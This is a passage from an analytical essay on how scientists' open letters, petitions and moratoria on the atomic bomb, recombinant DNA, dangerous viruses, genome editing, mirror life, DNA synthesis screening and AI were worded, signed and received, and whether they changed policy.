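In a memo of 24 July 1945, Compton told the Army that voters strongly favoured option 2 and that it was his own preference too. He had endorsed direct military use five weeks earlier, so he presumably saw no conflict between that and option 2. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that 87% had voted for military use, at least if other means failed to bring surrender. That qualification is essential because 108 of the 131 voters in that 87% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender first.

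Morton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same votes, writing that about two thirds of the scientists wanted a preliminary demonstration. *Unexpected Opposition* suggests that someone manipulated the figures to get 87%. This is too harsh, since the addition is correct, but a reader who saw only "87% for military use" would be badly misled. Morton also implies that Stimson's scientific panel considered the petition and the poll, which is impossible because the panel reported on 16 June and both came in July.

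The poll is still a useful check on the petition. Only 19 voters, or 13%, wanted to withhold the bomb from military use altogether, yet 70 people signed the petition. Some of the 70 may not have voted, but the gap supports Kirstein's main point that most signatories' opposition to using the bomb was conditional.

Daniels could have avoided much of the later argument by asking separately where the first bomb should explode and what should happen if Japan didn't surrender. A map or short description of a possible target would have helped even more.

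### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted scientists from both sides to warn of the danger together. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* explains that he came to see ideological diversity as critical and drafted the text to be acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Albert Einstein agreed that the list of signatories should be politically balanced.

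Russell sent Einstein the draft and then heard that Einstein had died. He thought the plan had failed until he found a letter at his Paris hotel, dated 11 April, in which Einstein agreed to sign. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* reproduces the letter. Einstein's signature gave Russell's launch in London on 9 July much of its drama, but it made the text hard to change because Einstein could no longer approve new wording.

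Besides Russell and Einstein, the signatories were Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Joseph Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. All but Infeld and Rotblat had Nobel Prizes, though Russell's was for literature. Although there were only eleven signatories, the organisers mistakenly left Born's name off the first release.

The eleven signatories held a wide range of political views. Joliot-Curie was a prominent French communist and led the World Federation of Scientific Workers, whose pro-Soviet reputation could have discredited the whole project. Infeld worked in communist Poland. Bridgman, an American physicist, had closed his laboratory to citizens of totalitarian states in 1939, and Muller had worked in the Soviet Union before becoming a fierce critic of its treatment of geneticists. The list showed that communists and anti-communists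 could agree, but not that any Soviet scientist agreed with them, because none of the signatories lived in the Soviet Union.

Russell made it possible for the signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to agree by asking very little of governments in its closing resolution. The resolution urges governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot further their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. It doesn't require either side to admit fault or give up a weapon first. The rest of the text goes further, welcoming an agreement to abolish hydrogen bombs as a first step and asking whether humanity will renounce war.

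Joliot-Curie and Muller each had a reservation about that surrounding text, and Russell printed both as notes. Joliot-Curie wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States" to the passage on renouncing war. This would leave room for revolutions and wars against colonial rule, which many communists supported. Muller took the mention of a general reduction of armaments to mean "a concomitant balanced reduction of all armaments". Many people in the West feared that if both sides gave up only their nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union's large army would give it the advantage.

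The notes showed exactly where two of the signatories differed from the others, and neither note applied to the closing resolution. Russell also did not have to find one phrase vague enough to hide both disagreements, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* used such a phrase, "emerging risks". The method works well with eleven signatories, but with a thousand the notes would be longer than the statement. An organiser could still let people choose from a few common reservations.

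Russell was less careful in describing what experts in general believed. He was properly cautious in writing that none of them called the worst results certain, only possible. But he also wrote that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", which is a claim about how knowledge and opinion are related across a whole field. He didn't explain how he had measured either, and gloomy experts would have had more reason than others to talk to someone preparing a warning.

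### The Mainau Declaration

On 15 July 1955, six days after Russell's launch, a second group issued a warning from the island of Mainau in Lake Constance. Otto Hahn, who co-discovered nuclear fission, and Max Born had led its preparation for a meeting of Nobel laureates in nearby Lindau. Only laureates could sign. Eighteen did so at first, and the total reached 52 within a year.

This rule meant the organisers didn't have to balance political views or decide who counted as eminent. It also limited the possible signatories to a small group, so a reader could look up how many living laureates had not signed. But a Nobel Prize doesn't make its holder an expert on nuclear war. The first 18 included Gerhard Domagk, who discovered an early antibacterial drug, and Paul Müller, who discovered that DDT kills insects. Their signatures showed that eminent scientists were alarmed, but added little technical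 evidence beyond the signatures of Born and Werner Heisenberg.

The laureates went further than Russell, who had been careful to call the worst outcome only possible. They warned that nations would cease to exist unless they renounced force even as a last resort. But they conceded that fear of nuclear weapons might be keeping the peace for now, and argued only that this couldn't last. Someone who believed in nuclear deterrence as a temporary measure could therefore sign.

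Born, Muller and Yukawa signed both statements, and Arthur Compton signed the one from Mainau. Byers notes that in 1946 Compton had proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs to keep the peace. The declaration doesn't show whether he had changed his mind by 1955, because a person can want every nation to renounce force and still want an international police force to be armed.

### Pauling's test-ban petition

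Linus Pauling, the American chemist who had signed Russell's manifesto, tried the opposite approach in 1957. After a speech in St Louis that May, he drafted an appeal with help from scientists at Washington University, including the biologist Barry Commoner. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks. Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, then sent it abroad, and in January 1958 he delivered the appeal, with more than 9,000 names, to Dag Hammarskjöld, the secretary-general of the United Nations. The total later reached 11,021, from 49 countries.

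The petition called for an immediate international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. This demand was narrower than any in the 1955 manifestos, and it was easy to tell whether governments had met it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones.

The appeal also made a scientific claim that specialists were disputing, that each added amount of radiation damages people's health and leads to more seriously defective children in later generations. If so, even the small dose each person receives from fallout does some harm, which adds up to many cases across billions of people. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue, replied that nobody had shown such small doses to be harmful. The 11,021 signatures couldn't settle this, because a chemist or botanist might sign from general distrust of nuclear weapons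 without having studied the effects of low doses. A short list of geneticists would have been better evidence about the genetic claim.

Pauling nevertheless generalized from the long list of signatures. In his 1963 Nobel lecture, he recalled telling Hammarskjöld that, in his opinion, the petition represented the feelings of the great majority of the world's scientists. He may have been right, but the petition didn't record how many scientists had seen it and chosen not to sign.

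In June 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security questioned Pauling in Washington about how he had gathered the signatures and demanded to know who had helped him. The signatories' names were not secret, since the United Nations already had them. Pauling refused to identify the helpers because he thought they would face reprisals. The subcommittee called him back in October and he refused again, but it did not charge him with contempt.

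The senators wanted to know whether communists had organised the petition. Knowing who collected the signatures would also have helped readers who only wanted to estimate scientific opinion. If a few professors collected most of the signatures from their own departments, 11,021 names are much weaker evidence than if they came from thousands of separate letters. But Pauling's fear was reasonable in 1960, and fewer people will collect signatures if they can expect a summons. He could have published the number of helpers, and how many signatures each had returned, without naming anyone.

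### From Pugwash to Beijing and Rome

Russell's manifesto also called on scientists to meet. They did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash organization's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) credits the manifesto with leading directly to that conference. Szilard was among the 22 participants, three of whom came from the Soviet Union, although none of the manifesto's signatories had.

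The meetings continued as the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Participants attend as private individuals, so they can explore an idea without committing themselves or their governments to it. A Soviet physicist who would never have signed a public statement with Americans could learn over several days which weapons limits they thought monitors could verify. But outsiders learned much less about what each participant believed, so the conferences could create common knowledge only among those who attended.

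The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, combine the two methods. Chinese and Western scientists meet privately for a few days and then publish a signed statement. They drew the nuclear parallel themselves in Beijing in March 2024, writing that during the Cold War scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needed to coordinate again. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Bertrand Russell's manifesto had no signatory from inside the Soviet Union, so in this respect the Beijing list was stronger.

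The Beijing signatories also proposed specific red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A diplomat who wants to pursue this rule can find respected researchers in China and the West on the list and talk to them.

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and others meeting near Rome combined warnings about nuclear weapons and AI in one text. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) ends by quoting Einstein and Russell's plea to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". It calls for an international treaty to keep meaningful human control over nuclear launches, and for the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons. It also asks governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI development by setting up shared mechanisms. AI company employees made a similar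 request the same month.

Two of the conditions contain qualifiers that weaken them. The proposed treaty would prohibit the "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear command systems, and few governments would describe their own plans as reckless. The declaration also opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt" it. A company that believed it could reliably monitor and halt the process could go ahead, whereas the rule from Beijing would still require a person to approve and assist.

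The declaration names no signatories. According to its text, it was "adopted by the participants", but the text doesn't show who they were, how many were laureates, or whether they voted. It also makes more than twenty requests, on subjects from cyberattacks to youth education. A participant who thought nuclear deterrence still necessary might have disliked the section on disarmament but accepted the rest of the text. The Rome declaration has no notes recording such reservations, unlike the 1955 manifesto, in which Joliot-Curie and Muller each had a note printed beside the phrase that troubled them.

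## Biotechnology: letters and moratoria since 1973

In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists published a letter asking everyone else to join them in stopping experiments they were worried about. They could stop their own work because the experiments took place in laboratories like theirs. Most of the physicists who signed warnings about the bomb had no say in whether anyone would use it.

The experiments joined DNA from different species. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut the same way. A biologist could therefore splice a gene from a toad or a virus into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

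### Two votes at the Gordon Conference

In June 1973, 143 scientists registered for the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. About 130 attended, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). On the Thursday, Herbert Boyer described how the enzyme EcoRI could join two plasmids, and a listener said that "now we can put together any DNAs we want to". *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that two researchers then asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. They got about half an hour on Friday morning, after many participants had left.

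Those who remained agreed to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences and its medical counterpart to set up a committee on the problem, but only a slim majority wanted to publicise it. Singer and Söll then sent a draft to all the participants. Peterson found strong support in this larger group for sending the letter, but again only a slim majority for publishing it in the journal Science.

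Asking two questions was sensible, because someone can want experts to examine a hazard without wanting it in the newspapers. Time's *Doomsday* says "the scientists" agreed to both, so readers can't tell how close the vote on publication was.

In what appears to be an early draft of their letter, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. At least one colleague who read an early version objected to the impression it gave of the work. The published letter has "may prove hazardous" instead, as quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. In the draft, Singer and Söll also attributed the concern to a majority of conference attendees. So many people had gone home before Friday's vote that it was weak support for that claim, but the poll by post gave the chairs better support.

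Science published the letter on 21 September 1973. Fredrickson gives 13 September in his main text, but his footnote and Peterson both give 21 September. Those at the Friday meeting had wanted every willing participant to sign, but the published letter carried only Singer's and Söll's names.

### The Berg letter of 1974

The Academy asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to take up the question. Berg had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. On 17 April 1974 he met six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

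In a letter to Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. They made a weaker request about a third type.

| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Type 1: new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they don't already have, or new combinations of resistance | Defer |
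| Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA | Defer |
| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully |

Peterson explains that the committee members agreed on deferring two types of experiment but disagreed about those involving animal DNA, a broad category with varying degrees of hazard. They therefore made a firm request to defer the first two types and a weaker request about animal DNA, so readers could see where they disagreed.

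The signatories also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Someone who thought the experiments would probably prove harmless could honestly have signed a statement worded that way.

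The letter was more than a warning because it listed specific work and its signatories did that work themselves. The recent advances it described included unpublished results from three signatories, David Hogness, Ronald Davis and Boyer. If one of them had started a Type 1 experiment that autumn, a nearby colleague could have noticed. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no promise that anyone could check in this way.

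The signatories gave up different amounts. Berg had shelved his own SV40 experiment three years earlier, so for him the letter partly confirmed an existing decision. Stanley Cohen and Boyer were building new plasmids with antibiotic resistance genes, and Type 1 came much closer to their work at the time.

This may be why Cohen's signature has an awkward history. Seven scientists attended the April meeting, but eleven signed the letter. Peterson lists the four additions among signs of support for it. Fredrickson, relying on a book by the journalist John Lear, gives a more complicated account. Cohen had asked to join the committee, but Berg reportedly turned him down because he wanted cancer researchers. The day after the meeting, Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had been there. He feared that the committee would restrict his field but not its members' own, and threatened to write a separate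 letter with Boyer. Berg then invited him to endorse the committee's letter, and added Hogness, Davis and Boyer after others at Stanford asked to be included.

If Lear is right, one of the four extra signers joined partly to avoid being left out of a decision about his own research, so the added names don't show that four independent experts read the letter and were persuaded. That doesn't make the letter worse, and it was surely better to include plasmid researchers in a call to halt plasmid research. But a reader in 1974 could not have guessed from the list how those names came to be added.

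The letter's weakest point is the condition for ending the moratorium. Near the beginning, Berg and colleagues asked for a delay until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. In the closing sentence, they asked for a delay until "attempts" at evaluation had been made and the outstanding questions had reached "some resolution". Making attempts is much easier than finding adequate methods. They named no one to judge whether either condition had been met, although the meeting they proposed was the obvious place to decide this.

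Some reactions show how the letter's precise wording helped. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum endorsing the letter's aims, "but not necessarily the scope". He pledged to stop his Type 1 experiments and not to start any of Type 2, and he could be that exact because the letter had numbered the types. The precise wording also made copying errors more serious. The version printed in Nature was missing some words, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson took it to ban research he had been doing for years. He wrote to the journal that he wished the biologists had been less pompous.

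According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it. A company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a notice with one shipment to Singer's laboratory, making it a condition of sale that nobody use the enzymes for the deferred experiments.

### How Asilomar reached its consensus

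The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants, made up of 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg took suggestions on whom to include but decided the final list himself.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference wanted to discuss how to do the research safely, and left out biological warfare and the question of whether the research should be done at all. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of Science for the People, a radical group that wanted the public to have a say. Beckwith couldn't come, and the organisers turned down the younger member he suggested as a replacement because they wanted senior scientists. Nine members of the group sent an open letter calling for a longer moratorium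 until the public could take part. Participants received copies on the third morning but never formally discussed it. Any agreement at Asilomar was therefore among people who mostly wanted to resume the work.

Three working groups reported on different kinds of experiment. The group on animal viruses thought most experiments could proceed under the existing safety rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, refused to sign and attached a minority report asking researchers to wait until safer viruses or plasmids were available to carry the DNA. A day later the group unanimously issued an amended report, which accepted that some experiments needed such "biological containment". Lewis's minority report may have persuaded the majority, which refusing to sign would probably not have done on its own.

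On the last full evening, lawyers told the participants about negligence, liability and the government agencies that might regulate them. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show the world that they could finish what they had begun. The organising committee then stayed up most of the night writing a provisional statement in six sections.

Everyone received a copy on Thursday morning, and Berg had until noon. When someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred something more informal. But Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, forced an early vote by proposing the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority voted for it by show of hands. After that, Berg declared general agreement on some points, took informal polls on others, and listened to a long argument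 over how dangerous particular experiments were. One participant cried out that the others had "prostituted" his group's careful report.

As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who was in favour of the text "as a provisional statement". Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording, which had changed since the morning. About four people raised their hands against it. Fredrickson names Cohen, James Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, but Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky also told him that they had voted no. That makes five, which agrees with Kourilsky's memory of "four or five". Fredrickson does not say how many voted in favour or abstained.

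The best-known dissenters wanted fewer restrictions. Watson had called for ending the moratorium without adopting the detailed rules that one working group proposed, and Lederberg feared that such recommendations would become law. Watson and Cohen had both signed the Berg letter seven months earlier. They may have changed their minds about the risk, or they may have supported a short pause for deliberation but disliked the resulting proposals.

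Raising a hand for the statement did not always mean full support either. Anderson voted for it because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and so "couldn't be completely negative". He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". The version most people now quote is a later one, which Science printed in June 1975 over the names of the five organisers, after the Academy had reviewed it. The other participants did not sign anything.

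Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is less its rules than its model of scientists governing themselves. The vote showed that nearly all of a hand-picked group of specialists, short of time and worried about outside regulation, could accept a draft. Whether self-governance worked is a separate question.

### Two lists about dangerous viruses

In 2014 scientists produced rival statements about another kind of experiment. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had modified bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do, hoping to learn which mutations to look for in nature. In 2012 they and 37 other flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause, similar to Berg's. It lasted about a year, and by 2014 the work had resumed. That summer, news of accidents with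 anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories, and of forgotten vials of smallpox, made many people doubt that such laboratories were safe.

A group led by the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July and issued a statement as the Cambridge Working Group. A second group, Scientists for Science, replied with its own statement later that month.

| | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
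|---|---|---|
| Subject | Creating new, highly transmissible strains of dangerous viruses | Research on potentially dangerous pathogens in general |
| Main claim | An accident could start an outbreak that nobody could control | Laboratories can do the research safely, and it is essential for understanding disease |
| Request | Curtail the experiments until there is a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of risks and benefits | Rely on safe facilities and trained staff, and avoid limiting the types of experiment |
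| View of Asilomar | A modern version could be a starting point | The comparison is weak, because extensive rules already cover this research |
| Signatories | Epidemiologists, microbiologists, and experts in biosecurity, law and ethics | Mostly virologists and other microbiologists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka |
| Names | 18 at first, later more than 300 | Roughly 200 |

An outsider could not tell from these totals which view was more common, for the same reason that counter-statements on AI can't show which view is more common. The outsider also could not simply trust whichever group knew more. The virologists knew more about what happens inside a high-security laboratory, but their grants and careers depended on the experiments. Epidemiologists knew more about how an outbreak would spread after an escape, and had almost nothing to lose if the experiments stopped.

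The texts of the two statements are more useful than their lists of signatories. The statements don't quite contradict each other, because the Cambridge group wrote about making new pandemic strains and Scientists for Science defended a far larger field. Someone could think that work on dangerous pathogens is generally safe and essential, and still want to halt the few experiments that make bird flu spread through the air. The statements conflict directly only on whether to limit types of experiment at all.

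The two groups also disagreed about whether research can be assessed in advance. The Cambridge group wanted somebody to estimate the risks and benefits in numbers before the work continued. Scientists for Science replied that the results of research are often unexpected and take years to prove useful, so nobody can weigh them accurately beforehand. Waiting for a credible assessment could mean waiting forever if that is right, but the same argument would excuse almost any experiment if it is wrong. An outsider could have described one experiment to both groups in detail, including the virus, the laboratory and the purpose, and asked every signatory whether it should go ahead. A few hundred answers would have been more informative than the two lists of signatories.

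Both groups did support more discussion, and in October 2014 the US government stopped funding some of these experiments while it reviewed them.

### Genome editing in 2019 and mirror life in 2024

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. The following March, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 colleagues from seven countries published *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* in Nature. They wanted countries to promise a fixed-term ban, perhaps five years long, on making genetically modified children. The signatories included Berg, then in his nineties, and two pioneers of the CRISPR editing method, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang.

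"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (2019) did not require its signatories to stop any work they were doing, unlike the 1974 letter from Berg's committee. It exempted laboratory research and the treatment of existing patients, so their own fields could carry on. It also explained how the moratorium might end in much more detail than most AI statements do. After the fixed period, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, explained its reasons and judged that its own society broadly agreed. "Broad societal consensus" is as vague as the "strong public buy-in" of the 2025 superintelligence statement, but at least each country would decide for itself whether it had been reached.

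David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, did not sign this one. He had chaired the committee behind a 2018 international summit on genome editing, and he objected to the word "moratorium" because he associated it with firm rules, which he thought unwise while the science was moving so fast. He still thought He Jiankui had acted irresponsibly, and he agreed with Berg that nobody should yet do what He Jiankui had done. Berg signed and Baltimore did not because of that one word, much as the word "pause" later divided people who worried about AI.

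In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They had a good reason to keep it separate from the treatments their members develop, because a scandal could damage those treatments. That October the start-up Preventive announced about $30 million for research into whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its founders said they would not go ahead unless it was, but investors were evidently willing to fund work toward a use that a moratorium would prohibit.

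The mirror-life warning of December 2024 concerned bacteria that nobody could yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and organisms use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants.

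Thirty-eight scientists described this danger in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, a short article in Science published with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create them, which Berg and colleagues had not quite done.

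The long report makes specific claims that critics can check, which the 22-word extinction statement does not. An immunologist who doubts the mirror-life warning can look up the report's account of how a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system and try to refute it. It is less clear what the 38 names add, because few people are experts in all three of immunology, ecology and cell synthesis, so each author presumably relied on the others for large parts of the argument.

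Some of the authors did have something to give up. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. But the authors thought such a cell was at least a decade away, so most people gave up little by promising not to make one. That is an argument for asking for such promises early, before researchers have a productive method to defend. Cohen and Boyer already had one by the time Berg's committee met.

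Scientists debated the proposal during 2025 at meetings in Paris and elsewhere, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Most objections concerned which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image proteins in China, argued in Nature that restrictions should not stop research on mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs. The 38 authors did not want to stop most of that work either, but a ban on research with the "goal" of making a mirror bacterium leaves room for dispute, since the same components could be used to develop drugs or build a cell.

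Fredrickson points out that the experiments participants at Asilomar feared were also the ones that could have shown whether their fear was justified. The risks of mirror life are a little easier to study, because researchers can learn something without making the organism, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

### The DNA screening letter of June 2026

Many ways of making a dangerous virus involve ordering DNA from a company that makes it to order. The customer sends in a sequence and receives the molecule by post. Many large suppliers already voluntarily screen orders by comparing them with known sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is.

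On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined biologists, former officials and DNA companies in asking Congress to require screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* names two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), as the main organisers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists 69 signatories and 58 "additional" ones.

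Ben Brooks, a signatory quoted in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), called the signatories "unusual bedfellows". They include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but also Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized the pause letter for ignoring the real risks of AI, and Nathan Lambert, who found *The MisAnthropic Statement* too strong. The economist Alex Tabarrok and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, also signed. So did five of the mirror-life authors, among them David Relman and Tom Inglesby, who had both belonged to the Cambridge Working Group.

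The drafters made this possible by separating the request for screening from the disputed question of how AI affects biological threats. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and that the evidence about AI's effect on present biological threats is "genuinely mixed". Suppose one signatory thinks AI has made an attack no more likely and another thinks it has made one ten times more likely. If screening is worth its cost on the first estimate, it is also worth it on the second, so both can sign without the statement resorting to a phrase as vague as "emerging risks", which *Pacing the Frontier* uses.

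The operative sentence begins with "the undersigned support" and endorses mandatory screening and recordkeeping in the United States. The text around it makes claims about AI, including that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. A sceptic could accept that claim and still doubt that a lack of such answers is what stops people from making weapons.

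Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, omits these qualifications and reports that the executives warned Congress that AI makes it "too easy to design and create bioweapons". The signatories had described a "real possibility" that barriers of knowledge would erode. Wormuth, a former Army secretary who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), was closer to the text when she explained why she signed, writing that AI and DNA synthesis together "can meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse".

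The AI executives were asking for rules on another industry. A screening law would not delay their models, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a burdensome restriction on their own work. Four people from the DNA company Twist Bioscience also signed, including its chief executive. Signatures from DNA companies seem stronger evidence because their staff would have to do the screening, but a company that already screens gains from a law that makes its cheaper rivals do the same. Both industries' interests favour safety here, and the DNA companies' willingness is still useful evidence that the rule is workable. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum, and regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, among its dangers.

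Even a narrow request leaves some things open. The signatories wanted a consistent national standard, but also suggested that states consider their own requirements, based on existing guidelines. One signatory argued in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, that differing state rules would be easy to evade and that a rule without audits or consequences is effectively voluntary. The letter doesn't mention audits or penalties, so a signatory who wants heavy fines and one who wants a light certification scheme might not discover that they disagree until Congress writes the details.

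On 5 November the White House issued a screening policy with penalties, but it binds only people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research. They will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from companies that do not screen orders. A week later, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reported that bills in both chambers could close this gap. It urged Congress to pass a combined version early in its next term, whereas the signatories had asked for action "this session".

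## Whether statements changed policy or conduct

A government can do much of what signatories ask without having heard of them. Truman never saw Szilard's final petition, which asked him not to decide to use atomic bombs until surrender terms had been published and Japan had refused them. Events still followed roughly that order. On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China published their terms, and Japan's prime minister then publicly dismissed them. An American plane dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. It is arguable whether the terms were detailed enough to satisfy the signatories.

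To separate influence from coincidence, it helps to ask exactly what the signatories requested, what happened afterwards, what else was pushing decision-makers the same way, and whether the decision-makers' own records, such as speeches, minutes and memoirs, mention the statement. A mention is good evidence that somebody read it, although politicians also quote famous warnings to justify decisions they have already made. The absence of a mention is weaker evidence that the statement had no influence, because an adviser may have passed on the argument without its source.

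### The pause that nobody took

No leading developer announced a pause in response to the March 2023 letter. In April, Sam Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter rather than agreeing to pause, and he added that the company was building other things on top of GPT-4. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. To show that the letter delayed anything, someone would need an internal schedule with a training date that moved after March 2023 and a message explaining why.

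The letter had a clearer effect on politicians. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published their own open letter. They wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns, though not its more alarmist claims, and asked Ursula von der Leyen and President Joe Biden to convene a global summit. This passes the test of records because the lawmakers named the pause letter. But they didn't ask for a pause, and they had other reasons to act. ChatGPT was less than five months old, and Italy's privacy regulator had just blocked it.

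### From 22 words to Bletchley Park

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* makes no specific request, so it is fairer to judge it by what its organiser wanted. Its preamble says that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the short text aimed to overcome this. That seems to have worked quickly, because Downing Street and the White House were soon answering questions about the statement.

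People often link the statement to the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. But he had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models in April. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of that meeting mentions "existential threats". All three signed the statement six days later, so any influence they had on Sunak may have come from the meeting rather than the statement.

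The best evidence of a link is Sunak's speech on 26 October, in which he read out the 22-word sentence and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. He used the sentence to explain why a prime minister was talking about losing control of AI, though he also told people not to lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but didn't mention extinction.

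The statement therefore probably made it easier for Sunak to put extreme risks on the agenda. There is much less reason to think that he would not have held a summit without it. Government emails from the week between the statement and the summit's announcement could settle the question.

### The Red Lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* called for an international agreement that would be operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Governments have less than four weeks left and are far from meeting those terms.

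In their answers to common questions, the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe a much more modest goal. They say that by the end of the year, someone could initiate a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a joint ministerial statement launching treaty negotiations. Someone who signed the operative sentence may have expected a working agreement, but the organisers would apparently have accepted the start of talks.

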